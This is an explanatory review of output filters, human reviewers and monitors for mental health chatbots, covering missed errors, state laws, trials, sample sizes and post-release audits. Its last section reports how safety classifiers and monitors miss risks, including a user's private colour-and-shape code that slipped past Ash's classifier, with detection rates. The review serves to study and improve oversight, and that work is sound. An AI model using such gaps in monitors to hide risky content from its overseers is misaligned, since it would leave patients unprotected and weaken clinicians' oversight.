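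### How many errors clinicians miss

All of these arrangements assume that clinicians will recognise a bad reply when they read it. The most direct evidence comes from patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their doctors. Some health systems now have a language model draft the answer, which a physician edits and approves before sending.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each erroneous draft, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

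The study was a small simulation, and physicians might be more careful with their own patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. Errors would probably be much rarer in practice, and people tend to become less watchful when they seldom find any.

Clinicians can catch errors better in other settings. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what they remember, and a garbled word is often obvious. The paper adds that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Reviewers face the same problem with a reply that comforts a patient but leaves out the planned exercise.

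Careful editing also takes up the time that the drafts were supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used the drafts infrequently and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts eased their workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations, which concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. Busy clinicians therefore have a reason to skim the drafts, which feels safe when the writing is fluent.

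### Combining an imperfect filter with an imperfect reader

The example judge from the earlier sections shows how much the arrangement matters. It has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. If 500 of 10,000 drafts break a rule, it flags 1,375 drafts, fewer than a third of them correctly, and misses 75 violations. The example also assumes that a clinician recognises one violation in three, as in the portal study, and that every correction works.

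| Arrangement | Drafts the clinician reads | Violations that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| The filter corrects every flagged draft | 0 | 75 |
| A clinician reads every draft, with no filter | 10,000 | 333 |
| A clinician decides what to do with each flagged draft | 1,375 | 358 |
| The filter corrects flagged drafts and a clinician reads the rest | 8,625 | 50 |

On these assumptions, having a clinician rule on the flags is much worse than letting the filter act alone, because the clinician releases 283 violations that the filter had caught. However, the clinician also keeps some of the 950 acceptable drafts from being changed by the filter. This is a reason to let the filter add crisis numbers by itself and save the clinician's time for rules about avoidance, where needless rewrites do more harm.

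The estimate that 358 violations would reach patients is probably too high. The physicians in the portal study had to find errors in ordinary-looking drafts, but a clinician reviewing a flagged reply knows that something may be wrong. Clinicians would do even better if the checker named the rule and quoted the offending words. If they recognized 90% of the flagged violations, about 118 violations would reach patients. That is still more than the 75 that get past the filter alone, but the clinicians would also have approved many good replies that the filter had wrongly flagged.

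The last row has the opposite weakness. Only one in 115 of the drafts the clinician reads would contain a violation, and the filter would already have missed it. A clinician who knew that software had approved every draft might also trust it too much and catch fewer than one in three violations.

Developers could measure how often clinicians catch violations by occasionally adding drafts with known violations to the review queue and counting how many are found. A safeguard would need to stop these drafts from reaching patients. Without such a test, a low number of corrections could mean either that the chatbot is safe or that tired reviewers are missing violations.

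### What the law requires

Some US states now require a licensed professional's involvement, however well a filter works. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and supplementary ones such as preparing notes, but they remain fully responsible for what the AI produces. If they use AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing.

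The Act also bars professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations or a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

Supervision like Therabot's would therefore probably not be enough for a chatbot that offered therapy in Illinois, because the chatbot talks to clients directly and staff read its replies only afterwards. The ban on detecting mental states could also affect safety features. Crisis classifiers look for suicidal intent, and Lyu and colleagues' checker grades a user's distress. It is unclear whether the ban covers software that does this only to protect the user. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so an app sold as a wellness tool may escape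 these requirements, even if people use it much as they would a therapy chatbot.

Vermont followed in June 2026 with H.816, which, according to Valley News, requires a licensed professional to check any mental health advice that AI produces before a patient sees it. New Hampshire considered a bill to treat AI mental health tools as unlicensed practice, but the interested parties couldn't agree and legislators sent it to a study committee.

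A rule like Vermont's makes the definition of "advice" very important. "That sounds exhausting" is presumably not advice, while "It's completely fine to stay home tonight" probably is. The medical students who labelled AMIE's conversations had a written definition and still disagreed about a fair number of turns. A developer might want to use a classifier like g-AMIE's guardrail agent to send only the advice to a clinician. If the law allowed this, any advice the classifier missed would reach the patient unreviewed. Even when a clinician did read the advice, the law would not ensure that they noticed any errors in it.

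## What trials with patients show about filters

The fourth step in the argument for filtering is that fewer violations mean less harm, which needs evidence from patients. The simulated tests with the filter on and off measured only replies, and supervised trials such as Therabot's tested the chatbot, its safeguards and its staff together. No published trial seems to have switched only the filter on and off for real patients.

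### The Woebot trial

In October 2023, Campellone and colleagues began a two-week trial with 160 US adults. They randomly assigned 81 to the generative version of Woebot and 79 to the older version, whose replies people had written in advance. Both versions helped users name their mood, challenge negative thoughts and write down things they were grateful for. The researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

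The generative version had the safeguards described in the first section. Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and saw no violations. During the trial, no participant had a serious adverse event or an adverse event related to the app. The classifier for concerning language flagged at least one message from about 25% of people using the generative version and 17% of those using the scripted one, a gap that chance could easily explain.

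The reviewers found no violations among the 2,207 generated replies, but they checked only that each reply gave no advice or diagnosis, contained no offensive language and stayed on topic. A reply can go wrong in many other ways. The reviewers also came from the study team at Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot. Besides the remark about hangovers, they disliked three replies in Spanish to a single user. The paper counts these three as passes in its results but calls them a "guardrail break" in its limitations.

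Participants also saw fairly little generated text. Those using the generative version averaged 267 exchanges each, or about 21,600 in total, so only about one in ten can have included a generated reply. Most of the others were presumably scripted.

Users were about equally satisfied with the two versions. The generative one seemed better at identifying their problems. Users confirmed that its description was correct 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one. But the trial was too small to test such differences reliably, and it didn't report whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved. The only evidence on harm is that no serious adverse events occurred over two weeks among people at fairly low risk.

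### Why a scripted chatbot can't isolate the filter

The scripted version of Woebot had no drafts to filter. The two versions therefore differed both in how the replies were written and in whether software checked them, and the trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

The trial doesn't show whether the output checks prevented any violations. Participants would have seen 2,207 acceptable replies if the language model had never broken a rule in its drafts, but also if it had broken a rule in 100 drafts and the checks had caught them all. The comparison with the scripted version would have looked the same in both cases. A count of rejected drafts would help to tell them apart, but Campellone and colleagues don't give one.

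The comparison is still useful to a company deciding whether to replace a scripted product with a generative one, because it tests the complete product that users would receive. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study", which would remove the safeguards to measure what each one contributes.

### Filters in other studies

Few of the chatbots researchers have studied had an output filter. Among the 21 systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only Woebot and a German chatbot called Clare R clearly had one. A third, DrBot, used GPT-3.5 to refine another model's replies and limit harmful content, which resembles rewriting every draft. Clare R's filter deliberately flagged too much and passed the flagged text to human moderators. But the study of Clare R in the review was a survey of who used it and what they expected, so it provides little evidence about whether the filter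 worked.

The review reports no test that isolated an output filter. The closest test was a preliminary evaluation of Limbic Care, a chatbot that supports group therapy in England's health service. Clinicians rated the chatbot higher when it included a software layer that interprets users' messages and guides the conversation. That comparison tested the whole layer, before any patients used the system.

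Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that systems with several kinds of safeguard appeared to do better than simpler ones. This is plausible, but the systems also differed in their models, users and tasks. Only the Woebot and Therabot trials formally monitored adverse events, and no study defined what counted as an adverse event, so some harm could have been missed.

A system can use a second model call without having a filter, as a more recent trial shows. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested overit, a chatbot that helps people question painful beliefs about a past relationship. At each turn, one call to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply. A parallel call reviews the last three exchanges and records whether the user has reached any of five milestones, such as identifying a limiting belief or considering another explanation. The chatbot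 can't move past its second phase until the user has identified a limiting belief. The parallel call therefore helps pace the session, but it doesn't check the reply before the user sees it.

The researchers assigned 121 adults to one session with the chatbot overit and 133 to surveys only. After a week, distress on a 16-item scale had fallen by about 5.4 points more in the chatbot group, but this advantage shrank to 2.9 points after about a month. About a third of participants didn't complete the one-week survey, and only the chatbot group saw a personal "recovery score", which may have affected their answers. Because the control group had no chatbot, the trial can't show whether the evaluating call helped or whether overit worked better than an ordinary supportive conversation. Menzel and colleagues recommend comparing overit with another chatbot next.

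### What a small sample without failures proves

A trial that finds no violations is reassuring only if it included enough replies for violations to show up. If each reply independently has a probability p of breaking a rule, the chance of seeing no violations in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n replies with no violations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

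For Woebot's 2,207 replies, the limit is about 1.4 violations per 1,000. But replies to the same person are not independent, because someone who keeps asking for medical advice gives the chatbot many chances to break the same rule. Allowing for a modest correlation of 0.05, as in the trial design below, raises the limit to about 3.1 per 1,000. The limit for harm depends on the number of participants. None of the 81 participants had a serious adverse event, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, or roughly one person in 27.

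*Designing a safe generative AI-powered chat assistance system for mental health* (Okike, Eche and colleagues, 2026) has an even smaller sample. It describes Tapaway, an app that delivers emotional freedom techniques, in which people tap points on their body while thinking about something distressing. Ordinary software moves the conversation through ten fixed stages and can switch it to a final crisis state, while a language model supplies the wording. In the evaluation, the app detected all ten crisis cases, a sensitivity of 100%.

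The detector caught all ten crises, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate of 69.2% to 100%. A detector that missed three crises in ten on average would still catch ten in a row almost 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so this result can't confidently rule out a detector that poor. Raising the lower limit to 95% would have required about 72 crisis cases without a miss, and raising it to 99% about 367.

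The students who used Tapaway also reported much less distress at the end of a session than at the start. The study had no control group, so this doesn't show that the app caused the improvement, let alone that its safety controls did. Okike and colleagues describe the result as a sign of feasibility and call for controlled trials.

### Fewer errors without a clear benefit to patients

The best evidence on whether catching errors helps patients comes from a system that checks clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must read the warning but can ignore the advice.

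Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the tool recorded its warnings without showing them to anyone. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 visits per group, even if visits were independent. The study had follow-up data for about 7,900 and 7,300 visits in the two groups, so it leaves open whether fewer errors helped patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician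 does, so even a real reduction in errors may barely change average outcomes.

AI Consult also differs from a chatbot filter in that a clinician decides how to act on each warning. In the first month, clinicians often ignored the warnings, and Penda had to coach staff before the tool had much effect. An automatic filter avoids this problem, but no clinician checks for its mistakes before they reach the patient.

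### A trial that would isolate the filter

A trial of a filter should give everyone the same model, prompt, input checks and crisis support. Software would check every draft in both groups but correct failed drafts in only one. Both groups should wait equally long for replies, or the trial would partly measure how patients react to delays. Researchers should randomise people, not individual replies, because a bad reply can affect the rest of a conversation.

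Clinicians who don't know which group a reply came from would then rate how well it follows the rules and how useful it is. A judge model would be cheaper, but it might overstate the benefit. In the Kenyan study, GPT-4.1 put the fall in treatment errors at 22%, while physicians put it at 13%. Researchers would also need to record symptoms, crises, requests for human help and how many people stopped using the chatbot.

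The number of replies needed depends mainly on how rare violations are. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number per group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the violation rates without and with the filter. If the filter halves serious violations from 1.0 to 0.5 per 1,000 replies, the formula gives about 47,000 replies per group. That many replies would contain only about 47 violations without the filter and 24 with it.

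This calculation assumes replies are independent. The intraclass correlation measures how alike replies to the same person are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each person receives 30 replies and the correlation is 0.05, the required number of replies is multiplied by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.45. The trial would then need about 115,000 replies from 3,800 people in each group. With a correlation of 0.10, the trial would need about 184,000 replies per group.

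The table shows how the required size changes with the target, assuming 30 replies per person and a correlation of 0.05.

| Fall in violations per 1,000 replies | Replies per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 10 | 690 | 23 |
| From 1.0 to 0.5 | 115,000 | 3,800 |
| From 0.15 to 0.05 | 385,000 | 12,800 |

A small trial could therefore show whether a filter reduces common faults, such as leaving out a referral. Showing whether it reduces rare and serious faults would require a trial far larger than Woebot's or Therabot's. Reading the replies should still be manageable, since one clinician spending ten seconds on each could read 230,000 in about 640 hours.

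Showing that a filter reduces harm to patients is even harder. Suppose 1% of users suffer serious harm during a trial. If the filter halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 people per group to detect the change. But a filter can prevent only harm that results from replies it would correct. If those replies caused one in five serious harms and the filter prevented half of those, the rate would fall only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Detecting that would take about 148,000 people per group, and only a trial of a very widely used chatbot could recruit that many.

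### Whether to leave some patients without a filter

If a trial withheld the filter from its control group, those patients would receive replies that the checker had marked as dangerous. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* (Boit and Patil, 2025) argues that researchers can't ethically withhold necessary safety components. Boit and Patil propose a chatbot whose output filter would look for uncompassionate or overly commanding language and for banned content, such as information on lethal means. If a draft failed, the system would regenerate it or send a prepared reply, and it would log the change. They haven't tested the design. They plan to compare the full chatbot with a simpler one, but both would have the filter and the crisis detector, so the comparison would show only what the other components add.

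Their objection is strongest for rules that guard against obvious danger. If software detects that a reply describes a lethal method, sending it anyway for the sake of a trial would be hard to justify. But calling every filter necessary assumes what a trial would test. A filter can do harm by replacing good answers or making a distressed person feel dismissed, and most of the systems in the review ran without one. When experts are truly unsure whether a safeguard does more good than harm, a randomised trial can be ethical.

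One compromise is to keep the undisputed rules on for everyone and randomise the rest. The filter would block "You can restart sertraline at 100 mg a day" for every participant. But a rule against encouraging avoidance could do harm by causing needless rewrites, so researchers could reasonably switch it on for a random half of participants. The trial would then measure the added effect of that rule, but not the effect of the whole filter.

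Researchers could instead randomise how strict the filter is, which would give everyone some protection. But the groups would differ less, so the trial would have to be larger. If there is one serious violation per 1,000 drafts, a lenient filter that catches 85% of them leaves 0.15 per 1,000 and a strict one that catches 95% leaves 0.05, assuming that every correction works. Detecting that difference would take 385,000 replies per group (last row of the table). A trial of strictness might be more useful for measuring false alarms, which are common enough for a small study to detect.

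Developers can test a filter without random assignment if their chatbot already operates without one. They can run a checker silently in the background, as Penda did with its shadow mode, and record which replies it would have changed. This measures sensitivity and false alarms on real conversations without changing anyone's care. But it is harder to justify for a chatbot than for a clinic, because Penda's patients had a clinician making the decisions. If the checker flagged a reply that encouraged suicide, the developer could not reasonably leave it for later analysis, so the most serious flags would have to alert someone at once.

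The option that requires the fewest resources is the blinded comparison of drafts and replacements suggested earlier, which leaves the filter on for everyone. Each draft serves as its own control, so the comparison needs far fewer replies. If a filter prevented one serious violation in every 2,000 replies and never spoiled a good one, about 16,000 drafts would probably be enough to show an improvement, and clinicians would have to compare only the drafts that the filter had changed. The log that Boit and Patil propose would supply the drafts and replacements. This method can't show how patients would have reacted to the drafts they never saw, so it tests whether the filter's corrections improve replies but not whether they reduce harm.

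### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any trial to catch before release, so developers also need to look for them in ordinary use. *Beyond Simulations* describes an audit of the chatbot Ash in which a judge model searched 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Clinicians read the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and confirmed 80 misses. In 77 of these, the chatbot had provided crisis resources anyway. In another case, a user had made up a private code, with shapes for self-harm and colours for levels of risk. The classifier missed the later coded messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help. Patients can therefore still get support when a safety layer misses a risk, and a layer that detects a risk may add little to what the model would have done without it.

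The audit could still overlook risks that the judge missed. To estimate how many, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's verdicts. Six involved risk, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, at most about 0.5% of all conversations contain an unaddressed risk. That figure is low partly because few users were at risk. The rule is too rough for only six cases, but a more exact calculation shows that six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among risky conversations. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 risky conversations without a failure. If one conversation in 100 is risky, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 to find that many.

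An automated monitor could narrow the search. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues tested one called ASTRA in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026). ASTRA uses GPT-5-chat to review whole conversations for eight kinds of problem. Four concern the user, such as thoughts of self-harm, and four concern the chatbot, such as flirting or responding badly to a crisis. Three clinicians wrote 100 artificial conversations for the test and made about half of the problems subtle.

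ASTRA found all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. It did less well at detecting the chatbot's own failures, which matter more for judging a filter. It caught 17 of 23 inadequate or harmful responses to self-harm (74%) and 17 of 25 conversations with rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks (68%). It raised no false alarms about responses to self-harm in the other 77 conversations, but the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 5%. If one in 1,000 real conversations contained such a failure, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms for each failure. Szoke and colleagues say their results don't show that ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

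A monitor with 74% sensitivity could still help in a trial if it missed violations equally often in both groups. It would count fewer violations, so the trial would need about a third more replies, and clinicians would have to confirm the flags. But if the monitor tended to miss the same violations as the filter, it would overstate the filter's benefit, because the violations left in the filtered group would be those the filter had missed. Clinicians would therefore need to read a random sample of unflagged replies from both groups.
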